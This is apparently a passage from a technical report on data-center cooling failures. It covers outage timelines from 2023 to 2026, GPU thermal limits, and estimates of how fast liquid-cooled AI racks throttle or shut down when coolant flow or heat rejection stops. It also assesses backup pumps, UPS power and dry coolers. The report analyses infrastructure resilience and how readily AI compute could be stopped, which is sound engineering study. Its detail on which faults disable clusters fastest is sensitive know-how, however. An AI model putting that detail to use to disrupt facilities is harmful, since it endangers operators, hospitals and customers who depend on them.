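On 7 May 2026 an Amazon data center in Northern Virginia overheated. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduces Amazon's status updates in full. According to the updates, customers' virtual machines and disk volumes began to fail at 4:20 p.m. Pacific time because of a "loss of power during a thermal event". More than 14 hours into the outage, Amazon explained that servers had automatically shut down when temperatures passed their operating limits. This suggests that the loss of power was probably a result of the heat rather than an electrical fault, and that the first servers probably shut down automatically rather than being shut down by staff.

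Amazon's updates don't say when or why the cooling failed. The best available account is from a customer. Coinbase's *A postmortem of our May 7, 2026 outage* (2026) says that several chillers in one hall failed at the same time, at 7:20 p.m. Eastern (4:20 p.m. Pacific). Amazon says its servers began to fail in that same minute. A hall with chilled water in its pipes would be unlikely to overheat within a minute of losing its chillers, so Coinbase may have mistaken Amazon's start time for the time of the chiller failure. InfoQ's *Coinbase Postmortem Reveals How a Localized AWS Failure Triggered a Multi-Hour Trading* (2026) also says that several cooling units failed together, but its source is Coinbase. The time between the loss of cooling and the first shutdowns is unknown.

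Amazon moved traffic for most services away from the affected zone at 5:06 p.m. It had restored power to some of the equipment by 9:12 p.m., but could restart more racks only as it brought more cooling online. Cooling capacity returned to its earlier level at 1:50 p.m. the next day, 21.5 hours after the first failures. Most of the affected machines came back after that.

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, reported that its matching engine, which pairs buyers with sellers, ran on five servers close together in the overheated building and needed three of them. Trading had largely halted by 7:48 p.m. Eastern. At 9:29 p.m., more than two hours after the first failures in the building, Amazon terminated the virtual machines on three of the five servers, and the engine stopped. A training job spread across many GPUs usually depends on all its machines, so it too would probably halt when the first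 few failed, unless its software could restart it without them.

Coinbase had no automatic way to move the engine elsewhere, so its engineers changed the code during the outage and created new machines outside the affected group of servers. They reopened full trading at 3:49 a.m., about 13 hours before Amazon's cooling recovered. The engine was unable to run normally for about eight hours, while overheating kept much of the hardware off for most of a day.

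CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’* lists SageMaker, Amazon's service for building and running AI models, among the affected products. The Next Web's *AWS was hit by overheating in northern Virginia, knocking Coinbase offline* notes that over the previous year the region had added a lot of AI equipment, which runs hotter and denser than older cloud servers. Nobody outside Amazon knows whether such equipment was in the hall or contributed to the failure.

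Amazon's servers had shut themselves down this way before, in Tokyo in 2019. A software bug disabled a cooling control system (The Stack, 2026). The cooling was supposed to run at full power if that happened, but in one data center it shut down. Engineers' attempt to blow the hot air out of the building also failed, and servers switched off when they passed a set temperature.

### Portsmouth and the Netherlands, summer 2026

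In June 2026, during another British heatwave, with outdoor temperatures reaching 35°C or more, the chillers failed at a data center on the grounds of Queen Alexandra Hospital in Portsmouth. The hospital declared a critical incident and postponed some planned appointments and procedures, according to *Британская больница Queen Alexandra объявила о критическом инциденте* (2026), from the Russian technology site ServerNews. The article gives no timeline for the data center, so it shows only that the kind of failure that disabled two London hospital data halls in 2022 could still happen four years later.

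Google's outage in the Netherlands the following month has the fullest timeline of any outage since London. It began with a three-millisecond voltage drop at 16:24 Pacific time on 15 July (01:24 the next morning in the Netherlands). Google Cloud reports that the drop knocked out a chiller controller, which then failed to signal the water pumps to restart. The chillers still had power but shut down because no water was flowing. A second source of cooling, normally available, was out of use because of construction at the site.

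Part of the hall also had a power failure, which makes the first half hour hard to interpret. One of two backup power systems did not take over, and a row of equipment lost both its supplies when an overloaded breaker tripped. An alert for high temperature and failed network switches arrived at 16:32, eight minutes after the pumps stopped, but the power fault could have caused the switch failures. By 17:05 some switches were above 60°C. Four minutes later, customers of one service began to lose their connections.

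All six clusters of one storage service shut down automatically at 17:32, 68 minutes after the pumps stopped. These were the first failures that Google clearly attributes to heat, and they came 12 minutes before monitoring alerted engineers to the hall's rising temperature. The hall reached 44°C at 18:29, above the limit for safe operation. At 18:37, four more storage machines failed from overheating and the first customer server went down. Staff began switching off servers and network equipment at about 19:00 and had turned off everything they could reach by 19:55, three and a half hours after the pumps stopped.

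During the outage, Google told customers it had "proactively" shut down the storage clusters to protect them, but the final report says the clusters "failed and were shut down automatically". Early notices from other companies may be wrong in the same way, because an operator still working out what happened can easily describe a thermal shutdown as precautionary.

Two hours is a long time for a hall with no water circulation. Google doesn't give the starting temperature, but if it was about 25°C, the hall warmed by an average of 0.15 K a minute, about a ninth of the rate in the example hall with no cooling. The hall may have been lightly loaded for its size, and the row without power gave off no heat.

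Overheating can also make a controlled shutdown harder, because staff normally send shutdown commands over the network and the heat can make network switches fail. A server behind a failed switch is cut off from its users but may keep computing until its own sensors turn it off or someone shuts it down in person. Google's statement that staff shut down all "reachable" devices doesn't specify how many they couldn't reach or whether those were already off.

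Staff restored the cooling at 21:05 after restarting the pumps by hand. The storage service was fully back at 23:55, but the last customer servers were not healthy until 08:42 the next morning. Google planned to set earlier alerts for cooling problems. It also planned to improve, by October 2026, the software that triggers shutdowns when a hall heats up quickly, so a similar failure might lead to an earlier precautionary shutdown.

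### Failures that stay out of the record

These outages are the small share of cooling failures that backup equipment or staff could not contain. Microsoft's Michael Hughes counted 20 faulty chillers in the Sydney outage. Seven evidently restarted on their own, and staff restarted another eight in time. Only the last five led to overheating, and there would have been no outage if staff had reached them sooner.

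The large cloud companies publish detailed reviews of only some outages. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history*, the page has included only reviews of "broad issues" since June 2022, but it used to include every issue the company had communicated publicly. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, promises a public summary when a problem has a broad and significant impact on customers. It published one for the Tokyo outage in 2019 but had published none for the Northern Virginia outage by July 2026.

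Operators also have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Goldman Sachs paused a planned $1.3 billion bond sale for CyrusOne after the Aurora outage, and Citigroup reminded investors that tenants can sometimes end their leases over cooling failures.

If two halls lose cooling for an hour and only one overheats, the public hears about that one. Published outages therefore overrepresent halls that heat quickly and failures that are hard to repair, which affect the times in opposite ways. A typical cloud hall might last longer without cooling than the halls in these reports.

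Very fast failures can go unreported for a different reason. If a single liquid-cooled rack loses its coolant flow and stops within a minute, few customers may notice. If one company rents a whole GPU cluster, it may be the only customer that knows about a failure, and it doesn't need a public status page. The Abilene outage became public because journalists were covering a business deal. So the lack of documented GPU shutdowns within seconds or minutes is weak evidence that they don't happen.

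The published times also depend on what staff were trying to do. In every case where the response is known, they were trying to repair the cooling and keep services running. In the Netherlands, they began the general shutdown half an hour after the hall had passed its safe limit. Someone who wanted the machines off could have ordered a shutdown as soon as the cooling failed. The shutdown times below are therefore better evidence of how long an operator can wait than of how fast it can act.

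Storage was among the first equipment to fail in Sydney, West Europe and the Netherlands, as it had been at St Thomas' Hospital. Disks may tolerate less heat than processors, or operators may notice storage failures sooner because so many services depend on storage. If a GPU cluster lost its storage first, its processors might keep running while the job stalled, unable to read new data or save its progress.

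Times in the table start at the loss of cooling unless the entry gives another starting point. A dash means no time or explanation is public.

| Outage | Published cause | First failures from heat | Wider shutdown by staff | What stopped the machines | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney, August 2023 | Voltage dip stopped chillers | 1 h 47 min | Began at 2 h 51 min | Some automatically, then staff | Chillers 3 h 29 min; most services about 14 h |
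| Brookhaven, August 2025 | UPS failure stopped chillers and pumps | – | – | Power loss, then staff | – |
| West Europe, November 2025 | Cooling failure, reason not public | – | – | – | More than 9 h after first effects on customers |
| Aurora, November 2025 | Cooling towers not drained before freezing weather | Markets stopped about 12 h after first notice to customers | – | – | Markets down more than 10 h |
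| Abilene, early 2026 | Winter weather disrupted liquid cooling | – | – | – | Several days |
| Northern Virginia, May 2026 | Chillers failed, reason not public | – | – | Automatic shutdown, at least at first | Cooling 21 h 30 min after first failures |
| Portsmouth, June 2026 | Chillers failed during a heatwave | – | – | – | – |
| Netherlands, July 2026 | Voltage dip stopped water pumps | 1 h 8 min | From about 2 h 35 min to 3 h 31 min | Storage automatically, then staff | Cooling 4 h 41 min; last servers 16 h 18 min |

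## Liquid-cooled GPU racks and the loss of coolant flow

No public report of an outage has so far included a timed account of a liquid-cooled GPU rack losing coolant flow. The best available evidence is a simple heating calculation, two tests on less powerful processors, and estimates from engineers and equipment makers. It suggests that GPUs at full load would begin to throttle within several seconds of the coolant stopping, whereas an air-cooled hall usually takes minutes to overheat. Spare pumps and backup power are meant to prevent a complete stop. If the coolant keeps moving but cannot release its heat, the GPUs take longer to overheat.

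### Why dense racks moved to cold plates

*Experimental evaluation of direct-to-chip cold plate liquid cooling* (Heydari, Gharaibeh and colleagues, 2023) puts the limit of conventional air cooling at 20 to 30 kW a rack. NVIDIA's largest AI systems have far exceeded that limit since about 2024. Its GB200 rack, which holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, draws about 120 kW (NVIDIA, 2025). The later GB300 rack draws 135 kW and can peak at 155 kW, according to Lenovo, which sells a version of it. The *High Density Reference Design for AI* (2025), from the power and cooling equipment maker Vertiv, allows 142 kW for each GB300 rack. Schulz and Ye write in *The Anatomy of a Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling System*, an article from the data center operator Equinix, that AI racks can now exceed 200 kW and are heading toward 1 MW.

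Air can't remove heat fast enough from a 120 kW rack. By a rough calculation, air warming by 20 K would have to flow through the rack at about 5 cubic meters a second to carry that heat away. Water warming by only 10 K could do it at a little under 3 liters a second.

NVIDIA packs the GPUs this tightly so that all 72 can exchange data as if they were one processor. The copper cables that link them can carry data fast enough only over short distances. Individual chips have also become harder to cool with air, and a GPU in a GB300 rack can draw up to 1,400 W. In the Uptime Institute report *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling*, Davis and Bizo (2023) expected chip power to drive the wider move to liquid cooling more than rack density would, because fans use more and more electricity as chips get hotter.

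### From full speed to shutdown

While coolant is flowing, a chip settles at a steady temperature:

chip temperature = coolant temperature + chip power × thermal resistance

Thermal resistance is how many kelvins hotter than the incoming coolant a chip runs for each watt of heat it transfers. Heydari and colleagues measured it for single cold plates, and *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) uses the same relation to estimate chip temperatures across whole racks. For example, with coolant at 35°C and a resistance of 0.022 K per watt, a 1,000 W chip would run at 57°C.

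A cold plate's thermal resistance depends on the coolant flow. When the flow stops, little heat can leave the plate, so the chip, the metal and the trapped coolant heat up together. The GPU throttles, then shuts down if throttling doesn't reduce the heat enough. The job running on the GPU usually fails when it shuts down, but the rest of the server may stay on until its own sensors or the management software turn it off.

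NVIDIA's monitoring software, nvidia-smi, reports the temperature limits for both steps to anyone with access to the machine. *Nvidia-smi GPU T.Limit/ GPU Shutdown T.Limit Temp*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, explains how to read them. In the thread's example, software begins to slow the GPU above 90°C, the hardware slows it further above 92°C, and it shuts down above 97°C. The user who worked this out didn't name the GPU. Limits for particular models are harder to find:

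| GPU | Throttling | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 85–86°C | 89°C |
| H100 | 87°C | 90°C |
| H200 | 87°C | 90°C |
| GB200 and GB300 GPUs | No public figure | No public figure |

Most of these figures come from *GPU Infra Deep Dives*, a personal blog, so they are uncertain. Dell's *PowerEdge* support note backs up the A100 figure, warning that a fully loaded A100 may reach 85°C and start throttling when the surrounding air is above 28°C.

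The GPU's main temperature reading can also be lower than the temperature of its hottest part. The blog describes an H200 whose main sensor reads 65°C while one of the memory stacks beside the processor is at 98°C and already throttling. In such a GPU, the memory could slow the work before the processor reached its own temperature limit.

### Six seconds without flow, three minutes without heat removal

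The energy balance gives a first estimate of how long a GPU would last. This estimate assumes a chip that produces 1,000 W, the same as the largest heaters in Heydari and colleagues' test racks. ASHRAE's *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a call for research proposals due in December 2025, also includes plans for tests at up to that power. The estimate also assumes that the chip, its cold plate and the trapped liquid can together absorb 200 joules per kelvin (J/K), about as much as 400 grams of copper and 11 grams of water combined.

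1,000 W ÷ 200 J/K = 5 K a second

A chip that starts at 57°C and throttles at 87°C would use up its 30 K margin in six seconds, or in just over four at 1,400 W. The heat capacity of 200 J/K is an assumption, and the time is proportional to it, so a cold plate with half the heat capacity would give half the time. The coolant also takes a moment to stop flowing after a pump loses power. ASHRAE wants researchers to find out how long, and expects it to depend partly on the pump's size.

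Throttling might not prevent a shutdown. On an H100, the shutdown limit is only 3 K above the throttling limit. If throttling cut the power from 1,000 W to 200 W and almost none of that heat escaped, the chip would warm by 1 K a second and shut down three seconds later. On these assumptions, a GPU would go from full speed to off in about nine seconds. Deeper throttling, or some heat escaping through the circuit board and hoses, would delay the shutdown.

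The time is much longer if the pumps keep running but the CDU can no longer pass heat to the facility water loop, because the moving coolant spreads the heat through the whole loop. A typical mix of water and glycol absorbs about 4 kJ per liter for each kelvin of warming. If a 130 kW rack's share of the coolant is 200 liters, that share can absorb about 800 kJ per kelvin.

130 kW ÷ 800 kJ/K = 0.16 K a second, or about 10 K a minute

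Because the coolant is still flowing, the thermal resistance stays about the same and the chip warms at the same rate as the coolant. A 30 K margin would last about three minutes. That time depends on the coolant volume, which varies with pipe length and the number of racks on the loop. With 50 liters, the margin would last about 45 seconds.

### What the experiments measured

In the main published test of a complete pump failure, at Binghamton University, Alkharabsheh and colleagues reported that losing coolant flow could lead to shutdown in less than a minute. They measured the time to throttling and restarted the pumps once the chips reached a certain temperature, to avoid damaging them, so the test doesn't show when the servers would have switched off.

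The rack held 14 servers of three types, with processors rated at 80, 95 and 160 W. Cold plates cooled only the CPUs, and fans cooled everything else. Two pumps circulated the coolant. The researchers switched off both while the servers were working at full load, at quarter load or not at all, with coolant at either 45°C or 20°C. The 160 W processors began to throttle after these times:

| Load | Coolant at 45°C | Coolant at 20°C |
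|---|---|---|
| Full | 23 seconds | 34 seconds |
| Quarter | 56 seconds | 82 seconds |
| Idle | 305 seconds | 353 seconds |

(The idle figures are doubtful, because the paper also states that idle servers did not throttle.)

Workload mattered more than coolant temperature. Starting with coolant 25 K colder gave a fully loaded chip only 11 more seconds before throttling. Servers with 80 W processors got through a 60-second failure without throttling. Heat also made the chips less efficient, raising their power at full load by 6 to 7.5% before throttling reduced it.

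These results support the six-second estimate for a GPU. In normal operation, one of the 160 W processors drew about 140 W and ran at 61°C. It took 23 seconds to warm by 26 K to 87°C, where it throttled, and it produced about 3,200 joules of heat in that time. A 1,000 W chip produces that much heat in about three seconds, so it would throttle in about that time if its cold plate held no more heat than the one in the test. A heavier cold plate, like the one assumed above, would delay throttling by a few seconds.

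The test is less informative about what GPUs would do after throttling. The temperature of the throttled CPUs leveled off instead of climbing toward shutdown, but air was already removing about a quarter of their heat before the failure, and a throttled CPU produces little more than that. A 1,000 W GPU would have to cut its power much further to reach the same balance.

ASHRAE says a liquid-cooled server throttles about 30 seconds after losing coolant flow, compared with a typical response time of 5 to 10 minutes for air-cooled servers. The 30-second figure comes from the Binghamton test, so it doesn't independently confirm that result. ASHRAE also notes that the processors in the test were far less powerful than today's. Its project would test newer chips in about 30 combinations of conditions, including different coolant temperatures and different shares of heat going to liquid and air.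 Work was to begin in April 2026 at the earliest.

In a larger test at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, by contrast, a 650 kW supercomputer with 24 racks of CPUs kept computing without coolant flow until the researchers restored it (Smith, Martinez and Irwin, 2020, *Cooling Performance Testing of Attaway's Negative Pressure CDU*). Its cold plates have metal fins on top, so fans can cool the processors if the liquid stops. The researchers switched off all three CDUs, waited about half an hour and then ran a demanding benchmark for eight minutes. The server fans sped up from 7,000 to about 23,000 revolutions a minute, which helped raise the machine's power draw by 57 kW. The CPUs, which had run at around 48°C with liquid cooling, reached 90°C or more, and some throttled.

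Cutting off the coolant doesn't always stop a liquid-cooled computer. Attaway could run without it because its racks averaged about 27 kW, which air cooling can handle. A GB300 rack draws five times as much, and its fans, which are meant to cool other components, could not remove the heat of 72 GPUs at full power.

### How vendor claims compare

Vertiv, which sells backup power for coolant pumps, makes the most dramatic claim, that a high-power chip can reach its thermal limit "in under a second" after the pumps stop.

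A 1,000 W chip releases 1,000 joules in a second, enough to warm metal and liquid with a combined heat capacity of 200 J/K by 5 K. The claim could therefore be true of a chip that was already within 5 K of its limit. For a chip with a 30 K margin to reach its limit in a second, everything absorbing its heat would need a combined heat capacity smaller than that of 90 grams of copper. That might describe a chip in poor contact with its cold plate, but it isn't representative of a healthy GPU. Vertiv's article also describes the gap between normal operation and shutdown as "measured in seconds", which is much closer to the calculation.

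Vertiv adds that 30 seconds without coolant is long enough to damage a chip permanently. This seems to conflict with its statement that automatic shutdown protects the silicon. In the Binghamton test, throttling held the CPUs at a steady temperature during a 60-second failure. Vertiv's warning that memory, power regulators and storage can lack the same protection may be better founded. However, *Design of an energy aware petaflops class high performance cluster*, which describes an earlier liquid-cooled GPU system, lists memory modules among the parts that throttle when they overheat.

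Other estimates are more moderate. In *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers*, written for Schneider Electric, McGlocklin says dense AI systems reach critical temperatures in "seconds". Davis and Bizo also estimate seconds for ordinary cold plates. They expect 30 to 60 seconds for two-phase cold plates, in which the boiling coolant keeps absorbing heat for a while without a pump. Servers immersed in a tank of liquid should last minutes, sometimes tens of minutes. Schneider also sells cooling equipment, and Davis and Bizo consulted vendors as well as operators, so none of these estimates is fully independent. But they agree with the calculation and the scaled-up Binghamton result. The evidence for a few seconds is fairly good, even though nobody has published a pump-failure test on a current GPU rack.

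Wild (2026), in *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*, also describes temperatures passing limits within seconds. That figure comes from the engineering firm Cundall's computer model of a site that loses grid power and has no backup for its cooling. The limits in the model are ASHRAE's thresholds, not shutdown temperatures.

### What throttling does to training and inference

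Training a large model usually means splitting each step of the calculation among many GPUs. The GPUs combine their results before starting the next step, so if one falls behind, the others have to wait. If one GPU in a job of 10,000 drops to half speed and everyone's share of the work stays the same, the calculation in each step takes twice as long, and the other 9,999 GPUs are idle for half of that time.

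Throttling is often uneven, which makes this problem more likely. The designers of the earlier GPU system chose liquid cooling partly because air-cooled servers often throttled, some more than others. Liquid cooling reduces the temperature differences but doesn't eliminate them. In Heydari and colleagues' test racks, some cold plates received coolant that other plates had already heated. Chips at the end of such a path start out hotter and would probably throttle first if the flow stopped.

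No operator appears to have published measurements of a large training run during a cooling failure, so the slowdown in practice is unknown. It could be brief, because if the coolant has stopped completely, the first GPUs may shut down within seconds of throttling, and the job will then fail.

A failed training job may restart. Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the job's progress from which it can resume. NVIDIA describes software for its GB200 racks that detects faults, isolates the affected hardware and restarts the job from a checkpoint. If only one rack lost its coolant, the job might resume on the others after a short interruption. A job would stay stopped only if too few working GPUs remained or someone prevented the restart.

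Inference, which means running a trained model to answer users' requests, usually degrades more gradually than training. An operator typically runs many copies of a model, and each handles its own requests. If one copy in 100 drops to half speed, total capacity falls by 0.5%. Users of that copy wait longer unless the software sends their requests to another one. The effect is larger when a single copy is spread over all the GPUs in a rack, because they depend on one another much as they do in training, but copies on other racks can keep running. Overheating a few racks would therefore do much less to stop an AI system that is answering requests than to stop a single large training job.

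### Spare pumps and backup power

Because GPUs can run only briefly without coolant flow, designers try to make sure it never stops. Each CDU in Heydari and colleagues' tests had two pumps, one of them a spare. Supermicro offers a 250 kW in-rack CDU with a backup power supply and two pumps that staff can replace while the unit is running. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) describes a test in which one pump malfunctions and engineers observe how the remaining pump responds.

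The Binghamton researchers also tried switching off just one of their two pumps. The flow fell by 32%, but this had little effect on the chips, even at full load with 45°C coolant. In a separate measurement on one server, the same drop in flow raised the chip's temperature from 61.1°C to 61.8°C. The rack held 14 servers, far fewer than its cooling system could support. With 42, the researchers expected a larger rise but still no throttling. A GPU rack running closer to the limit of its cooling might have less margin before throttling, and ASHRAE's project would test this on high-power chips.

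Spare pumps don't help if an entire CDU fails, so many sites install spare CDUs too. Bruno Berti of NTT Global Data Centers told DCD that NTT has spare CDUs and a second coolant loop, so staff can isolate a leak without shutting down everything on the affected loop. At the time, NTT had about 200 MW of liquid-cooled capacity and had experienced no major failures. At Sandia, automatic valves can switch each group of four racks to another CDU if the flow stops, and any two of the three CDUs can cool the whole machine.

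Other sites have less protection. Davis and Bizo found in 2023 that some racks came with a built-in CDU, no spare path for the coolant and no way to service the system without switching off the computers. Makers had designed many of these products for scientific computing, where an interruption costs less. Jacqueline Davis told DCD that vendors have also had less reason to build in spare equipment for AI, because an interrupted training run doesn't immediately cost an operator revenue. McGlocklin puts a single AI rack at $3 million or more, which gives vendors a stronger reason to include spare equipment.

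All the pumps can still stop at once if they lose power. Davis and Bizo consider this more likely than a mechanical failure because it usually follows a grid outage. Cooling without a UPS can take up to a minute to restart on generator power. An air-cooled hall can usually tolerate that delay, but GPUs on cold plates would keep drawing full power from the UPS without coolant flow, and would probably throttle or shut down well before the generators took over. ASHRAE is concerned that backup systems across the United States, worth perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars and designed for air cooling, will fail to protect liquid-cooled machines.

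The obvious remedy is to put the coolant pumps on a UPS as well, as the Binghamton researchers recommended. The pumps need relatively little power. Sandia's CDUs use about 1.6% as much electricity as the computers they cool, and Vertiv recommends a 90 to 120 kVA UPS for the three CDUs serving 4 MW of equipment, or 2 to 3% of the load. Vertiv advises a separate UPS for the pumps because their motors draw a surge of current when they start, which can disturb the supply to the computers. Its GB300 reference design has two such units, either of which can supply both cooling loops if the other fails. NVIDIA also wants no single point of failure at sites that house its GB200 systems, according to its *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*.

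Backup power for the pumps extends the time to failure from seconds to minutes, though it doesn't restore the chillers. If the building's water pumps have backup power too, all the water in the facility loop can absorb some of the heat. In Cundall's model, UPS power for the pumps and the hall's fans delayed the rise in temperature, though tanks of stored cold water helped more.

A single fault is therefore unlikely to stop the coolant flow in a well-protected GPU cluster, but an ordinary power cut could stop it in a poorly protected one. How much of the cluster stops also depends on the layout. A failed CDU built into one rack affects only that rack, while one that serves a row can stop the whole row. A leak can stop more machines, since staff may have to switch off everything on the loop to repair it.

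### The parts that still need air

Air still has to remove some of the heat from these racks. Lenovo puts the air-cooled share at about 10% for the GB300 rack, or 13.5 kW at normal full power. That is more than data centers were designed to supply to an entire rack just a few years ago, which Schulz and Ye put at 5 to 10 kW.

Fans in a GB300 rack cool the storage drives, the boards that distribute power within each server, and the modules that connect its network cables. Each of the 18 GPU trays has eight fans. The GB300's network adapters have cold plates, whereas fans cool both the networking and storage devices in the GB200 rack. The GB200's power supplies are also air-cooled.

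A hall could therefore lose its air cooling while liquid continued to cool the GPUs. Each rack would release about twice as much heat into the air as the racks in the 1 MW example hall, so the room would probably overheat in minutes rather than seconds. Lenovo specifies a maximum air temperature of 35°C for the trays. Above that, drives or network modules might fail and stall the job while the GPUs were still cool.

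## Losing chillers, outdoor heat rejection or water supply

A failure farther from the chip than the coolant pump overheats a GPU in minutes rather than seconds, because more water has to warm up first. A cooling tower that loses its water supply can keep working for hours or days on stored water. The newest GPUs can run with much warmer coolant than earlier designs assumed, so many sites built for them should need chillers only in very hot weather and may not need cooling towers.

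### Chillers and stored cold water

The 130 kW rack in the earlier example had about three minutes when only its 200-liter share of the coolant could absorb its heat. If only the chillers have stopped and the CDU still works, the facility water absorbs heat too. The trade magazine Engineered Systems published a model of an air-cooled hall with an assumed 10 gallons of chilled water per ton of cooling capacity, or about 11 liters per kilowatt. At that ratio, the rack's share of the facility water would be 1,400 liters, and the two loops together could absorb about 6,700 kJ per kelvin of temperature rise.

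130 kW ÷ 6,700 kJ/K = 0.02 K a second, or about 1.2 K a minute

A 30 K margin would last about 25 minutes. A compact liquid-cooled site may have far less water per kilowatt; with 3 liters, the margin would last about nine minutes. Air-cooled equipment in the same hall would probably overheat first. If the air warmed as fast as the water in the larger loop, it would go from 25°C to Lenovo's limit of 35°C in under nine minutes.

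Some chillers can restart within that time. The manufacturer Trane (2024) says its fast-restart models return to full load in about 250 seconds. Without that feature, its chillers take 15 minutes to reach 80% of full load. Engineers quoted similar times in 2013.

A tank of chilled water can keep the site cool for a limited time after the chillers stop. The chillers keep the tank cold while they run, and pumps send the stored water through the cooling system when they fail. At a 100 MW site where the water can warm by 10 K, the tank has to supply about 2.4 cubic meters a second. It would have to hold about 600 cubic meters to last 250 seconds, and more than 2,100 to last 15 minutes.

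Intel's *Thermal Storage System Provides Emergency Data Center Cooling* (2010) describes tanks that fed a high-density data center's chilled-water pipes during a power outage and prevented costly damage to the servers. Sty writes in *Designing for AI Workloads* that engineers now do something similar for AI racks, adding a small tank or enlarging the main loops so that temperatures rise slowly while the central plant responds.

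Cundall modelled a site that loses grid power. Without any backup, temperatures passed ASHRAE's limits within seconds. The proposed tank kept the water reaching every CDU within acceptable limits throughout the failure. Wild gives no other times, so it is unclear how many minutes the tank gained. When Cundall compared the model with a live test in October 2025, the predicted temperatures of the water entering and leaving the tanks were within 0.2°C of those measured. This is good evidence about the tanks but weaker evidence about server temperatures.

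Stored cold water can also help the chillers restart. In Sydney in 2023, the water was too warm for them to do so. Wild explains that very warm water can raise the pressure in a chiller's evaporator, where the refrigerant absorbs the water's heat, and the chiller may then shut down again a few minutes after starting.

Some new designs accept more risk here. NVIDIA's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview*, based on a design guide from August 2026, provides UPS power only for the part of the cooling plant that serves the core network and shared services, so the part that cools the GPUs has none. In a grid outage, the GPU cooling plant relies on the heat capacity of the water until generators start, then restarts automatically. The water helps only while it keeps circulating, and NVIDIA doesn't specify whether the CDU pumps have their own backup power. A site-wide battery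 could keep them running, but NVIDIA leaves the battery's size and use to each project.

Davis (2025), in *AI embraces liquid cooling, but enterprise IT is slow to follow*, suggests why operators might accept this. A cluster with tens of thousands of servers regularly loses some of them, so its training software already has to cope with scattered failures, though the loss of a whole hall would be harder to handle.

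### Warm water and fewer chillers

A site needs chillers when its coolant must be colder than outdoor air alone can make it. Vertiv's *A roadmap for the future chip coolant temperature* describes an agreement among hardware makers and data center operators, including AMD, Intel, Meta and NVIDIA, that new hardware should not need coolant colder than 30°C. They wanted to keep the required temperature from falling with each generation of chips.

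NVIDIA's 2026 Rubin systems can run on much warmer coolant. According to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, the coolant can enter at up to 45°C and leaves at about 55°C. The cold plates still keep the chips within their limits because heat flows from the chips to the cooler liquid. The 1,000 W chip in the previous section's example ran at 57°C on 35°C coolant and would run at 67°C on 45°C coolant.

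A cluster that can use warmer coolant can run without chillers in hotter weather. Suppose a dry cooler brings water to within 3 K of the outdoor air temperature and the CDU adds another 2 K. Without chillers, coolant at 30°C is then available only when the outdoor air is at or below 25°C, while coolant at 45°C is available up to 40°C.

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said at the CES trade show that "no water chillers are necessary" for the new systems. Shares of some chiller makers fell by as much as 10% within hours, according to the Uptime Institute (2026). Ali Heydari, NVIDIA's cooling director, says more cautiously that sites in some climates might need chillers for "maybe 1% of the year", or about 88 hours.

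*Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus*, a Stanford simulation study, supports the general claim. In its simulated 2.1 MW hall in Tampa, Florida, a dry cooler supplies facility water at 45°C all year but could not hold it at 32°C in summer. But the CDU adds 2 K, so the coolant reaches the racks at 47°C, slightly above Rubin's limit. The simulation also uses a typical year's weather, so it doesn't show how the site would perform in record heat.

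At a site like this, a chiller failure in mild weather would have no effect on the liquid-cooled GPUs, because the chillers would already be off. In very hot weather, the chillers might be lowering the water temperature by only a few degrees. If they failed then, the GPUs would run hotter and the operator might have to reduce GPU power, but the dry coolers would still remove most of the heat.

Other equipment may still depend on chillers. Rubin servers have no fans, but NVIDIA's reference design includes air handlers for the hall's other equipment. In the Tampa simulation, 20% of the computing heat escapes into the room. Water at 45°C is too warm to cool the room's air, so a small separate chiller does that. If such a chiller failed, storage or network equipment could still overheat and stall a job.

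Warm coolant also leaves GPUs less time when heat rejection stops altogether. The example chip would start 20 K below an 87°C throttling limit instead of 30 K below it. It would then last about four seconds without coolant flow, or two minutes if the CDU stopped passing on its heat. If every dry cooler fan stopped but the pumps kept running, it would last roughly 6 to 17 minutes, depending on how much facility water there was. (These times ignore the small amount of heat that dry coolers release without fans.)

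But dry coolers need much less backup power. On the summer days that the Stanford researchers plotted, the dry cooler's fans used at most 17 kW, less than 1% of the power used by the hall's computers. The chiller and cooling tower in a chilled-water version of the same hall used up to 386 kW, or 18%. Fans can also restart without the long sequence of checks that a chiller needs.

Chillers may remain in use, since a future generation of chips could need colder coolant again. Vertiv warns that GPU power is rising quickly and that making a finished site run colder than its design allows is expensive. An operator who expects to replace the GPUs several times has a reason to install chillers even if the first set doesn't need them.

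### How much margin is left on a 40°C day

A dry cooler's margin shrinks as the day gets hotter. At full load, the coolant temperature is the sum of three figures:

coolant temperature = outdoor air temperature + dry cooler gap + CDU gap

The water leaving the dry cooler is warmer than the air, and the coolant is warmer than that water. When the air is at 40°C and the coolant limit is 45°C, these two gaps can total only 5 K. The Stanford researchers assume a 2 K gap for the CDU, which leaves 3 K for the dry cooler. Getting the water that close to the air temperature takes large coils and a lot of airflow, so some operators will probably install smaller dry coolers and use chillers on the hottest days.

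With pumps and fans at constant speed, both gaps are roughly proportional to the heat passing through. If the GPUs produce half as much heat, the gaps are about half as wide. A site can therefore keep its coolant at 45°C on a hotter day by reducing its load. The table gives the share of full load that dry coolers alone could support for two sizes of cooler:

| Outdoor air | Large coolers (gaps total 5 K at full load) | Smaller coolers (gaps total 10 K at full load) |
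|---|---|---|
| 35°C | 100% | 100% |
| 40°C | 100% | 50% |
| 42°C | 60% | 30% |
| 44°C | 20% | 10% |

Capacity falls quickly once the air passes the design temperature, but not immediately to zero. An operator could also keep the load up and let the coolant get warmer. At 42°C outdoors and full load, the coolant at the site with smaller coolers would settle at 52°C. The example chip would run at 74°C, below an 87°C throttling limit. But NVIDIA promises full performance only with coolant up to 45°C. Rubin systems use about twice as much power as the previous generation, so their chips may have less margin than the example.

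High condenser pressure repeatedly tripped the refrigeration units at Guy's Hospital in July 2022, but a dry cooler has no compressor to trip. It keeps removing heat as long as the water is warmer than the air and the fans and pumps have power. A site that switches on chillers for the hottest hours could still lose capacity suddenly if they tripped.

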